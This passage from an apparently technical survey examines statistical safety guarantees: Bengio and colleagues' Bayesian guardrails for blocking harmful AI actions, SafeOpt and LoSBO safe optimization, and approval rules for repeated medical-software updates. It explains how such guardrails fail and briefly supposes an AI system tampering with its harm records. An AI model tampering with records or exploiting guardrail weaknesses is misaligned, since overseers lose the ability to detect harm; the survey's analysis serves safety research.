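| 9.9% | Yes | 0.2% |
| 0.06% | Yes | 60% |
| 0.03% | No | 90% |

The remaining 0.01% of the posterior probability belongs to other theories, each with too little to be in the set. The posterior average probability of harm is below 0.2%, but the bound is 60%. With a limit of 1%, a guardrail that used the average would allow the action, while one that used the bound would block it.

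The error level covers the whole run, unlike the bound of kδ for k rounds of high-confidence policy improvement. But in the 5% of runs that the guarantee doesn't cover, the true theory may drop out of the set, and the guardrail may then approve many harmful actions in a row.

### How many harmless policies the guardrail could block

Suppose the true theory has 50% of the posterior weight, and 1,000 other theories have 0.05% each. Suppose also that 1,000 proposed policies are all harmless under the true theory, but each of the other theories predicts certain harm from a different one. All the theories are in the set, so the guardrail blocks all 1,000 policies, even though each has only a 0.05% posterior probability of causing harm. If the true theory had 99% of the weight and 20 others had 0.05% each, the guardrail could still block 20 harmless policies. A single theory with a weight of 0.05%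 could make the guardrail block every policy if it predicted harm from all of them.

More data may not help, because a theory that predicts harm only from policies the guardrail blocks can match the true theory's predictions about everything the operator observes. The ratio of the two theories' weights then never changes. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some simple theories may wrongly predict harm however large the dataset is. They leave open how to limit the effect of these errors, but suggest having a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour.

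The same persistence can help against tampering. Suppose that under the true theory H means that harm occurred, while under a rival it means that the system recorded harm. The two theories make the same predictions until the recording fails, so a small enough α probably keeps both in the set until then. If tampering with the records counts as harm under the true theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

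### Independent data give a simpler bound

The results so far allow each observation to depend on earlier ones, as happens when an agent's past rewards influence its next action. The posterior may then never settle on the truth. If the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and no two theories imply the same distribution, the true theory's weight tends to 100%. After some point it is always the heaviest theory. The guardrail then needs only the theory j with the largest w_j × h_j, because

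w × h_j ≥ w_j × h_j ≥ w × h*

The first inequality holds because the true theory has the largest weight, and the second because j has the largest product. So h_j is at least h*. This bound doesn't involve α or the prior weight of the truth, but the theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough.

The number of trials needed to distinguish two theories depends on how different their predictions are. If the true failure rate is 1%, it typically takes about 120 trials to shift the odds by a factor of 20 against a theory that predicts 5%, and about 63,000 against one that predicts 1.1%. Bengio and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that trials are independent, and they prefer to make fewer assumptions in safety-critical decisions.

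### An experiment with an exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested guardrails on a bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, and receives a random reward. Their bandit has ten arms, each with a visible list of ten yes-or-no features. A hidden list determines which features count towards the reward, and an arm's average reward is the number of those features it has. Rewards vary around this average with a standard deviation of 1. The agent starts by treating all 1,024 possible hidden lists as equally likely, updates these probabilities after each reward, and favours arms with high expected rewards.

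The bandit explodes and the episode ends if a reward exceeds a threshold, which is set at the best arm's typical average reward. This imitates situations in which profit conflicts with safety. Otherwise, the episode ends after 25 steps, or earlier if the guardrail blocks every arm.

The researchers ran 10,000 episodes under each of several settings and compared four guardrails:

- The plausible-set guardrail used the highest probability of an explosion among the plausible theories. With α close to 0, it blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent.
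- The single-theory guardrail used the bound for independent data, although these data were dependent. It was about as cautious as the plausible-set guardrail with a low α.
- The averaging guardrail used the posterior average. It had no explosions when the limit C was small, but many when C was larger.
- The cheating guardrail used the true theory. It had almost no explosions at small values of C but many at C = 0.1.

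At intermediate values of α, the plausible-set guardrail performed much like the averaging one, and sometimes had both more explosions and less reward. So the experiment doesn't show that using the worst case is better than using the average. But the setup favours averaging, because the hidden lists came from the same distribution as the agent's prior.

The cheating guardrail allows explosions for a different reason. Like Galesloot and colleagues' shield, it limits the risk of each action but not the total risk. If each of 25 actions has a 10% risk of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion is 93%. Keeping the total risk at 5% would require a limit of about 0.2% per action.

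A separate test measured how often the plausible-set bound was higher than the true probability of an explosion. The agent chose arms at random for 10,000 episodes, with no blocking and no explosions. Each hidden list has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005, and there is no guarantee once α exceeds about 0.001. At larger values of α, the bound held far more often than the theorem guarantees. But for arms with a true explosion probability of 50%, it was usually too low when α was large. Most of the successes came from safer arms, so the overall success rate was a poor guide to how well the bound worked for riskier ones.

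### The truth needs prior weight, and nobody knows how much it has

The theorem requires α to be below δ × P(i*), but the operator doesn't know which theory is true, so in practice they have to choose the smallest prior weight the guarantee will cover. With α at 0.0005, the 95% guarantee covers only theories with a prior weight above 1%, and there can be at most 99 of those. If the true theory has a prior weight of 0.1%, the guarantee falls to 50%, and at 0.05% or less there is no guarantee.

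A realistic theory of the world may have far less weight than this. Suppose the prior halves a theory's weight for every extra bit needed to write it down. A theory of 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, would have a weight of about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and α would have to be below 4 × 10⁻³². The method may still be usable, because the evidence needed to exclude a rival theory grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. If the true failure rate is 1%, excluding an equally weighted rival with a 5% rate would typically take about 2,900 trials at this α, compared with 310 when α is 0.0005. But no number of trials can exclude a theory that differs from the truth only about actions nobody has tried.

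The guarantee fails if the prior gives the true theory no weight. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a fair coin and a prior split equally between two theories on which the coin is biased. If the probability of heads is 60% under one theory and 40% under the other, then 55 heads in 100 tosses give the first a posterior probability of 98%. As the tosses continue, the posterior never converges but keeps swinging between near-certainty in one false theory and near-certainty in the other.

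*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critical note on the paper, argues that this requirement makes the guarantee circular. Verifying the guarantee for a system that acts in the open world would require showing that the system's theories include an adequate model of that world, which is much of the safety problem the bound was supposed to solve. The objection is weaker in a closed problem such as the bandit, where the designer can list every possibility. Bengio and colleagues note that, for independent data, the posterior still concentrates on the theories closest to the truth when the true theory is missing. However, a theory that fits the observations closely can still be wrong about harm.

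### Computing the posterior

The bandit has only 1,024 theories, so a computer can calculate the posterior exactly. This is infeasible for a realistic system, and Bengio and colleagues expect the plausible set to be much harder to approximate than the posterior. They suggest training neural networks to estimate the posterior and to search for cautious theories. The guardrail would also have to allow for the networks' errors, including any that the agent had learned to exploit. Another open problem is how to turn a description of harm in ordinary language into an event with a definite probability.

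Matt MacDermott, who co-wrote *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, agreed in a forum post introducing the paper that the hard part is building the oracle, the system that supplies the posterior and the harm estimates. MacDermott described the aim as "a safety case involving proofs", not a formal proof of safety. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio is optimistic that more computing power will bring the estimates closer to the true posterior, even without unlimited data. But computing the posterior more accurately doesn't correct a prior that excludes the true hypothesis.

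### A later proposal returns to the average

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network trained to approximate the posterior over statements in ordinary language. A guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the estimated odds of harm too much. The estimate is a posterior average, so this design no longer uses the worst case over plausible theories. Its guarantee is also relative to the posterior, not the true world, and the paper leaves open whether the posterior gives enough weight to the real hazards.

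The main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would add too much risk even with the guardrail in place:

P( dangerous predictor ) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Bengio and colleagues group untrained predictors by how far their answers are from the posterior. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C_bad limits how much training can multiply that share. They argue that both are small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors and training never rewards a predictor for its effects on the world. They can't compute either number directly. Tests could show that R_shell is large, but couldn't certify that it is small.

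They illustrate the argument with a mental-health chatbot that causes severe harm only if the guardrail misjudges 10,000 conversational turns. If 1% of predictors misjudge any given turn, and the errors are independent, the share that misjudge all of them is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem doesn't assume independence, but this figure depends heavily on it. If a single mistaken belief caused all 10,000 errors, the share could be close to 1%.

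Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that many individually acceptable answers could add up to an unacceptable risk, so they separately assume that a guardrail using the exact posterior would keep the total risk within its limit. They also assume that withholding an answer is safe, and say that cases where abstaining is itself risky need a separate analysis.

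## SafeOpt: a proven guarantee lost through miscalibrated bounds

The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues proposed depends on the prior weight of the true theory, which its operator doesn't know. The safety proof for SafeOpt, an algorithm for tuning a system while it runs, similarly depends on a limit on how complicated the system's behaviour is, but users have mostly replaced the formula containing that limit with a simple constant.

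SafeOpt comes from *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015). One of its intended uses was choosing electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries, where a bad setting can be painful. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) applied it to a flying robot's controller. In both cases, every trial takes place on the real patient or machine, so it is a small deployment that the algorithm must classify as safe beforehand.

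### How SafeOpt decides what to try

Let f(x) be the expected performance of the policy with setting x, and let h be the lowest acceptable performance. Every setting that the algorithm tries must satisfy f(x) ≥ h. The operator supplies at least one safe setting to start from. Before each further trial, SafeOpt does the following:

1. It fits a Gaussian process to the results so far. This is a probability distribution over functions in which similar settings tend to perform similarly. For each setting it gives a predicted performance μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which is small near settings already tried.
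2. It computes a lower bound, ℓ(x) = μ(x) − βσ(x), and an upper bound, μ(x) + βσ(x).
3. It adds a setting x′ to the safe set if ℓ(x) − L × d(x, x′) ≥ h for some x already in the set. Here d is the distance between the settings, and L is a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast performance can change with the setting.
4. It considers the safe settings that might be the best or might help to enlarge the safe set, and tries the most uncertain of them.

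Suppose h is 5, L is 10, and a safe setting has a predicted performance of 9 with a standard deviation of 0.5. If β is 2, the lower bound is 8, and every setting within a distance of 0.3 becomes safe to try. If β is 10, the lower bound is 4 and the safe set doesn't grow.

### A Bayesian model with a frequentist promise

The first step uses a Gaussian process as a Bayesian prior over functions. If f were drawn from that prior, a β of 2 would give a lower bound that f(x) exceeds with 97.7% posterior probability. That probability applies to a single setting at a single time.

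The safety theorem makes a frequentist claim. It treats f as fixed and says that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the noise in the measurements,

μ(x) − βσ(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ μ(x) + βσ(x) for every x, after every trial

The theorem uses μ and σ only as numbers calculated from the data. Whether the bounds have the promised coverage depends on β.

The formula in the original paper gives very large values. If the prior variance is 1, the noise variance is 0.01 and δ is 1%, it multiplies σ by at least 260 at the first trial. A tighter formula follows from a doctoral thesis by Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori:

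β = B + (R/√λ) × √( 2 ln( det(I + K/λ) / δ ) )

B is an upper limit on the complexity of f, R limits the noise, λ is the noise variance the model assumes, and the matrix K contains the model's prior covariances between the settings tried so far. Since the second term is never negative, β is at least B.

### What happened with β = 2

In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) reported that every implementation they knew of used a rule of thumb instead, such as a constant β of 2, 3 or 4. The safety proof doesn't apply to these implementations, but a constant β could still be safe in practice, so they tested one.

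They first checked the bounds alone, using 100 functions with a complexity of 10 and 10,000 noisy datasets from each. With β at 2, the function left its bounds somewhere in an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 datasets. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, so the failures were concentrated in some of the functions. Not all of these failures would matter to SafeOpt, because the data covered only a quarter of the range over which they checked the bounds.

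They then ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on each of 100 functions, with 20 trials per run. They set h slightly below each function's average, so that much of the range was unsafe, and set L 10% above the value calculated from the true function. The Gaussian process used the same kernel, or covariance formula, that had generated the functions. A real user would rarely have such accurate information.

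| Method | Runs that did not start exploring | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0 | 0 | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0 | 0 | 76.69% |
| LoSBO (described below) | 0.018% | 0 | 0 | 90.90% |

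Final performance is the share of the distance from h to the function's maximum that the algorithm covered. Rows with a value for B use the tighter formula with δ = 1%.

With β at 2, SafeOpt broke the safety limit in 2,862 of 10,000 runs on the worst function, a rate accurate to within about one percentage point. The average rate across functions was much lower, but a frequentist guarantee has to hold for each function separately. With the correct B, no runs broke the limit, though almost a third never started exploring.

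A constant β can still be useful. Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge that SafeOpt has worked well in real applications, and conclude that in practice it gives "cautious" behaviour instead of a hard guarantee. That may be enough if a failed trial only means picking up the robot and starting again. But when a failure would injure someone, the operator can't find a good β by trial and error, because the algorithm is supposed to prevent those errors.

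### The limit on complexity

The obvious remedy is to use the correct formula, but this requires B, a bound on the complexity of f. That complexity is the norm of f in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a space of functions that the kernel defines. The norm is large for functions that change sharply between settings to which the kernel assigns a high correlation. If the prior variance is 1, a single smooth bump of height 1 has a norm of 1. A function that falls from 1 to −1 between two settings with a prior correlation of 0.9 has a norm of at least 4.47.

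Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of this norm and found none that lets an engineer turn ordinary knowledge about a machine into a number for B. Measurements can't determine B either. The simplest function that fits them gives only a lower limit on the norm, since the true function may have a spike between two measured points.

A wrong guess for B can make SafeOpt unsafe or keep it from exploring. When the researchers set B to 2.5 instead of 10, the worst function had violations in 1,338 of 10,000 runs, or about 13%, while the formula allows 1%. Doubling B to 20 kept every run safe but stopped about two thirds of them from exploring. An operator who sees SafeOpt stuck at its starting point may be tempted to lower B until the algorithm explores, which removes the protection.

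### A guarantee from the slope alone

Fiedler and colleagues' alternative, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), drops B and takes the Gaussian process out of the safety decision. After a trial of setting x with measured performance y, it adds x′ to the safe set if

y − E − L × d(x, x′) ≥ h

where E is the largest possible measurement error. The proof takes one line. The true performance at x is at least y − E, and it can't fall by more than L × d(x, x′) on the way to x′. The Gaussian process still chooses which safe setting to try next, so a badly chosen β can waste trials but can't cause a violation.

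LoSBO's guarantee is set-based. Ξ contains every combination of a function whose slope is at most L and measurement errors of at most E, and LoSBO is safe for all of them, with no error level δ. In the experiments, LoSBO had no safety violations and found better settings than SafeOpt did with the correct B, partly because LoSBO could explore with β set to 2.

The comparison gave LoSBO a valid L, just as it gave SafeOpt the true B in the third row. The tests with a misspecified model changed the kernel or its length scale, which sets how quickly the model expects performance to vary, but left L valid. If L is too small, LoSBO can approve unsafe settings. Suppose y is 8, E is 0.5, h is 5 and the operator believes that L is 10. LoSBO then approves settings up to 0.25 away. If the slope can reach 20, performance at that distance could be as low as 2.5.

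L may be easier to justify than B because it has a plain meaning, the most that performance can change per unit of change in the setting, and control engineers already use such limits. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) suggests deriving L from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) extends the method to several safety constraints and applies it to a real vehicle-control problem.

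Estimating L from trials is circular, however, because choosing safe trials already requires L. The slope also tends to be steepest near the edge of the safe region. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system whose error is multiplied by a constant *a* at every step. After 100,000 steps, an *a* of 0.9999 shrinks the error almost to nothing, while 1.0001 multiplies it by about 22,000. An L large enough to cover that jump would make the algorithm extremely cautious everywhere else.

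L is therefore easier to argue about than B, though not always easier to get right. A reviewer can ask an engineer why performance can't change faster than L and judge the answer, but an engineer can seldom give such a reason for B.

### Attempts to learn the limit from data

Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues consider L about as hard to estimate as B. They keep SafeOpt's approach and estimate B as the trials proceed. Their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the data, computes the norm of each, and uses one of the highest norms as its estimate. The estimate was too low in 2 of 200 test cases. On a function with a norm of 5, their algorithm stayed safe and found the best setting, while SafeOpt broke the limit with B set to 1 and explored too little with B set to 25. Their algorithm also tuned a real pendulum for 30 trials without a violation.

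The proof assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same distribution as the random functions' norms. Tokmak and colleagues admit that this puts them "essentially" in the Bayesian setting, so a misspecified prior can again invalidate the guarantee. The guarantee is also weaker than SafeOpt's. With their settings, the probability that a whole run is safe is at least 0.9 × 0.99, or 89.1%, and this bound holds only with 99% confidence.

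A second method avoids both B and L. In *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026) draw random functions that fit the data and use the highest and lowest values among them as bounds. This can handle functions with sudden jumps if the random functions have them too. The method again assumes that the true function is one more random draw, so it gives up the worst-case claim. Its safety theorem covers one trial at a time, with an error level of 10% in the experiments. The researchers tuned a pendulum for 20 trials without a violation, but if each trial had an independent 10% risk, 20 trials would still pass without a violation 12% of the time.

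*Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, May 2026) measures how the norm of the fitted function grows as the measured points get closer together, and extrapolates to its final value. The paper is a collaboration between the researchers who led the critique and these two replies. Its method works for functions somewhat smoother than the kernel requires. It needs noise-free measurements at points that are all safe to try, so it suits a function an engineer can compute offline, but not tests on a patient or a running machine.

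Most applications still set β to a constant such as 2 or 3, according to the September 2026 review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*. The review cites one study that traced safety violations to badly chosen Gaussian process settings.

### Counting violations

An operator with a simulator can test a safety bound without knowing B. The operator fixes β and every other setting in advance, simulates many environments, runs the algorithm many times in each, and counts the runs with at least one violation. Counting runs rather than trials matters because δ covers the whole run. If each of the 2,862 unsafe runs had contained a single unsafe trial, only 1.4% of the trials would have been unsafe.

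Some of the test environments should be unfavourable to the model. Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on 100 functions drawn from the same Gaussian process that it used as its prior, and it very rarely went below the threshold. Averaging over the prior can hide functions on which the bound fails badly. Harder cases include performance that varies faster than the kernel implies, a sharp drop just past the threshold, and larger or correlated measurement errors. Fiedler and colleagues observed violations when the model's length scale was four times too long, even with δ at 1%. Their figures for this test conflict, because the violation rate is 12.57% over all runs but only 9.43% for the worst function.

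The operator should report the worst environment as well as the average. In the table, the average for β = 2 is 3.95%, which would pass a 5% limit. The average when B is set to a quarter of its true value is 0.859%, which would pass a 1% limit. The results for the worst functions reveal both failures. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) also compares violations with an allowed rate, for a variant of SafeOpt that can fall back on standard care. It finds that the variant stays below that rate under several ways of collecting the data.

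It takes a fair number of runs to tell a violation rate of 5% from one of 10%:

| Runs in one environment | Violations allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 10% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 4.7% | 23% |
| 100 | 4 | 2.4% | 44% |
| 300 | 21 | 4.6% | 95% |

All three rules usually flag a rate of 10%, but only the last one usually accepts a rate of 5%. These numbers apply to a single environment. If an operator tests 100 environments with 300 runs each and the true rate is 5% in all of them, at least one will almost certainly fail by chance. With roughly 650 runs per environment, the chance of any false alarm would be about 5%.

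Selecting the worst environment also exaggerates its violation rate when each environment has few runs. With 100 runs in each of 100 environments and a true rate of 5% everywhere, the worst will typically show about 11 violations. The operator can correct for this by running the worst environment again and reporting only the new count.

More runs don't make up for testing too few environments. Fiedler and colleagues' million runs with the correct B produced no violations, but they covered only 100 functions. Without the theorem, that result would be compatible with violations on up to 3% of functions generated in the same way, and it would set no limit on violations for other kinds of functions.

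## Repeated updates to medical software and gradual decline

The error level in SafeOpt's theorem covers a whole run of trials. Most approval procedures set an error level for a single decision, but developers of medical software usually seek approval more than once. For example, a company can retrain a diagnostic program on data from new patients every month and submit each version for approval.

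### Twenty tests at 5%

Suppose a developer submits 20 unacceptable updates and tests each one on fresh data at an error level of 5%. The chance of at least one false approval is 64%, the same as for 20 candidate policies with independent errors. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009) give the same figure in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, along with the usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction. This divides the error level by the number of tests, as the insulin experiment did, so each update has to pass at an error level of 0.25%.

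The correction makes every test harder to pass. Showing that a failure rate is below 1% takes 597 trials without a failure instead of 299. A good update that fails 0.5% of the time has a 5% chance of passing, down from 22%.

The Bonferroni correction controls the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of at least one false approval in the series. The false discovery rate is the expected share of approvals that are false, counting the share as zero when there are no approvals. Five false approvals among 100 approvals would be consistent with a false discovery rate of 5% but would fail the family-wise standard. If every update is unacceptable, the two rates are equal, because any approval is false. According to *Online control of the false discovery rate in biomedical research* (2018), confirmatory clinical work typically uses the family-wise rate, while genomics and brain imaging,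 which involve very large numbers of tests, mostly use the false discovery rate.

A developer who doesn't know how many updates will follow can't divide a 5% error budget equally among them, but can split it over an endless series by giving the tth test a share proportional to 1/t². The 10th test then has an error level of 0.03% and the 100th has 0.0003%. If each update gets 1,000 trials, even a perfect record is not enough to rule out a 1% failure rate from the 27th update onwards. An update with that failure rate has a 0.0043% chance of completing 1,000 trials without a failure, which exceeds the 27th test's error level.

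Other ways of dividing the budget only postpone this. *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (2022) notes that the probability of a positive result still tends to zero as the tests continue. In *Online control of the familywise error rate*, Tian and Ramdas (2019) designed rules that lose less power when the tests are independent or depend only on neighbouring tests. Alpha-investing, which *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory* (2017) traces to Foster and Stine, restores some of the error budget after each positive result. This suits the false discovery rate, which allows more false approvals as approvals increase.

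All of this assumes fresh data for every test. Developers who reuse test data need further corrections, such as those in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022).

### Decline without a single testing error

Few updates improve everything at once, so approval rules often include a non-inferiority margin. With a margin of 5 percentage points, an update can pass even if the share of ill patients it detects is 4 points lower than the previous version's, provided it is better in some other way. Ten such updates would lower that share by 40 points, even if every test gave the right answer. Statisticians who study drug trials call this bio-creep. It happens when a slightly inferior drug becomes the standard for judging the next one.

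Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied bio-creep in software, where updates are much faster and easier than in drug development. They wrote in response to a US proposal to let manufacturers deploy changes under a procedure approved in advance. They simulated programs that detect a disease and judged each one by its sensitivity (the share of ill patients it flags) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). An update is acceptable relative to an earlier model if neither measure is more than 5 percentage points lower and at least one is higher.

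The result depends on which earlier model the developer has to use for comparison. Feng and colleagues tried the original model and the latest approved model, each with a test at the 5% level. They also designed two rules that require an update to be acceptable relative to every model approved so far:

- The count rule limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 time steps. Each test spends part of this budget and returns it on leaving the window. If the tests share the budget equally, each has an error level of a little over 1%.
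- The ratio rule allows more bad approvals if the program is really improving. It counts benchmarks, which are approved models that have proved better than the previous benchmark with no margin, and limits expected bad approvals to 0.2 times one plus the expected number of new benchmarks. Counting approvals instead would let a developer enlarge the budget by alternating between two models that are each acceptable relative to the other.

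Both rules compare a candidate with the oldest approved model first and reject it at the first test it fails. A bad candidate would have to pass every test to be approved, so each comparison can use the candidate's full error level, as with the slices in Zhang and colleagues' method.

### What happened in the simulations

The table shows averages over 50 repetitions of two scenarios. The number of models includes the original.

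| Approval rule | Gradual decline: models approved | Gradual decline: final sensitivity | Rise and fall: models approved | Rise and fall: final sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original | 1 | 0.788 | 1 | 0.697 |
| Compare with the original | 2.2 | 0.779 | 43.4 | 0.749 |
| Compare with the latest | 9.9 | 0.715 | 3.7 | 0.801 |
| Count rule | 2.0 | 0.778 | 2.9 | 0.799 |
| Ratio rule | 1.9 | 0.777 | 2.9 | 0.799 |

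In the first scenario, which ran for 200 steps, proposals alternated between lowering sensitivity and lowering specificity. Each lowered one by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25. Each proposal was acceptable relative to the model before it, but two in a row left both measures 1.25 points lower. When proposals were tested against only the latest model, sensitivity fell by more than 7 points and specificity by almost as much. Under the other rules, the drop was about one point.

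In the second scenario, the proposed models improved for 15 steps and then alternated between declining and improving every ten steps. Comparing updates with the original model worked poorly because, once the program had improved, an update could be much worse than the current model and still pass. Performance therefore rose and fell with the proposals. Comparing with the latest model worked well. Comparing with all earlier models did well in both scenarios, so a developer who doesn't know which one to expect has good reason to use that method.

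Neither error-controlling rule made a bad approval in either scenario. Fifty repetitions without a bad approval are still compatible with bad approvals in up to 5.8% of runs, so the simulations can't show that the risk is negligible. The guarantee permits many more, roughly 2.7 expected bad approvals over 200 steps, because its budget of 0.2 renews every 15 steps. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their rules can't control errors indefinitely without giving up a lot of performance. They suggest that human experts review the program thoroughly every couple of years, with the automatic rule handling updates in between.

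China's medical device regulator, the NMPA, has used a moving reference in practice. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, retraining on new data counts as a major change only if performance differs significantly from the last registered version. The manufacturer can handle a minor change internally. A small test may miss a decline, as with the rule in Zhang and colleagues' simulation that released a model unless a test detected harm. If sensitivity falls from 90% to 85% and the manufacturer tests each version on a separate group of 200 ill patients, an ordinary significance test will miss the decline about two times in three.

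### The price of caution, and changing rankings

Strict approval rules lower average performance when the updates are good. Feng and colleagues simulated a developer whose every proposal was 4 points better on both measures than the model in use. Over 20 steps, average sensitivity was 0.790 with automatic approval of every update, 0.771 with comparison against the latest model, and 0.753 with the count rule. Keeping the original model would have given 0.682. The ratio rule did slightly better than the count rule, at 0.757, because the rapid improvement increased its budget. The final models were almost equally good according to the study's table, but in its text the gap between the ratio rule and comparison with the latest model is 4 points.

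The drawback was larger in a simulation where the developer kept refitting the same kind of model to a growing dataset. Average sensitivity over 40 steps was 0.825 with either error-controlling rule and 0.922 with automatic approval. All of these programs ended at about 0.95, so the error-controlling rules delayed the improvement, and patients meanwhile got a less sensitive version than they could have had.

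Both guarantees assume that the patient population stays the same. Feng and colleagues tested this assumption by making performance rise and fall over time while keeping every proposed model worse on average than the one in use. The count rule still worked when the two models' performance rose and fell together, but it failed when they moved in opposite directions, because the worse model then looked better at certain times. In that case, final sensitivity was 0.633, compared with 0.773 for the original model. Part of that gap depends on where in the cycle the simulation stopped, and the average over the whole run differed by only 2.5 percentage points. The researchers note that errors are hard to define in this situation, since an approval that looks bad today may look very good two steps later. They recommend checking that the ranking of models is reasonably stable before using either rule.

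### Repetition under the other two definitions

If each of 20 deployed updates has at least a 95% posterior probability of being acceptable, the expected number of bad updates is at most one. If the prior is right, this limits the expected share of bad deployments to 5%, much as controlling the false discovery rate would. The chance of at least one bad deployment can be higher, and is again 64% if each update independently has a 5% probability of being bad. An assessor who wants to be 95% sure that all 20 are acceptable can require a probability of 99.75% for each. With a uniform prior, this takes 596 clean trials per update, one fewer than the Bonferroni correction requires.

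A set-based guarantee differs because every update can rely on the same set, Ξ. If Ξ contains the true environment, and each update is at least as good as its predecessor throughout Ξ, the twentieth version is at least as good as the original. One coverage probability is enough for the whole series, as long as the operator keeps the same set and the environment doesn't change. But if the set misses the true environment, all 20 updates could be bad. An operator who builds a new set from new data for each update, with 95% coverage each time, again has 20 separate chances of error.

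No definition stops tolerances from adding up. If each update may raise the failure rate by half a percentage point, 20 updates can raise it from 1% to 11% without any of them violating its guarantee. Dividing a total allowance of half a point among 20 updates would leave 0.025 points for each. The data needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size, so each comparison would need about 400 times as much data. Comparing each update directly with the original version takes much less data, and the original software can easily be run on the new cases. The rise-and-fall scenario shows why the comparison should also include the better versions that came later.

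### The Bayesian reply

Gelman and colleagues argue that a good Bayesian model usually makes corrections for multiple tests unnecessary. They seldom believe that an effect is exactly zero, so they worry less about false positives in the usual sense than about getting the direction of an effect wrong. A false approval gets the direction wrong, since the update seems better than the baseline but is worse.

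Their remedy is a multilevel model, which treats the effects under study as draws from a common distribution and estimates that distribution from all the data. Each estimate then moves towards the overall average, and noisy estimates move the most. Suppose that a developer's updates change performance by 0 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and that each test measures the change with a standard error of 2 points. An observed gain of 4 points is two standard errors above zero and would pass an ordinary 5% test. But the posterior mean is only

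4 × 1² / (1² + 2²) = 0.8 points

with a standard deviation of 0.89, so the probability that the update is an improvement is 81%. Reaching 95% would take an observed gain of about 7.4 points, or 3.7 standard errors. That is stricter than the Bonferroni correction for 20 tests, and the requirement is the same whether the developer submits one update or a thousand.

Gelman and colleagues simulated a study of exam coaching in eight schools where the true effects differed only slightly, and compared every pair of schools in 1,000 simulated datasets. The classical analysis found at least one significant difference in 47% of the datasets, and only 63% of its significant differences had the right sign. For the multilevel model, the figures were 5% and 89%. When the true effects varied more, the model became less strict, which a fixed correction can't do. However, the simulations drew the true effects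 from the kind of distribution that the model assumed.

The protection depends on having the right kind of prior. Scott and Berger (2010), in *Bayes and empirical-Bayes multiplicity adjustment in the variable-selection problem*, studied how to choose which variables to include in a statistical model. Their simulated data had ten real variables and up to 90 that were pure noise. With a fixed prior probability of 50% that each variable matters, the number of false positives rose from 0 to 10 as the noise variables increased from 1 to 90. Estimating the proportion of real variables from the data gave no false positives with 90 noise variables, but it also made weak effects harder to detect. The probability assigned to one real variable of moderate strength fell from 96% to 22%.

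The same distinction applies to the queue of 1,000 updates in which 95% were unacceptable. An assessor with a fixed belief that half of all updates are acceptable needs 293 clean trials to reach a posterior probability of 95%, while one who has learned that only 5% are acceptable needs 586. The second assessor makes no separate correction for multiple testing but needs about as much evidence as a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests would require.

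To learn that proportion, the assessor needs records of rejected updates as well as approved ones, and future updates have to resemble past ones. These conditions may not hold when a developer adapts its proposals to earlier verdicts or runs out of easy improvements. Scott and Berger show that a common approximation, choosing the single proportion that best fits the data, can produce an estimate of exactly 0 or 1. If a developer's first few updates all looked good, this method could put the proportion of bad updates at 0 and lead the assessor to approve the next one without a test.

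### Updating without a yes-or-no decision

Statistical tests for a long series of updates usually assume that the data keep coming from the same distribution. Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, considers this unlikely over long periods and proposes a method that learns from monitoring data how readily to approve updates. The program can also decline to make a prediction for a patient, which counts as a fixed loss. If the population changes by no more than a stated amount from step to step, the program's average loss stays below that fixed loss plus a margin. The guarantee therefore means little if declining to predict is very harmful.

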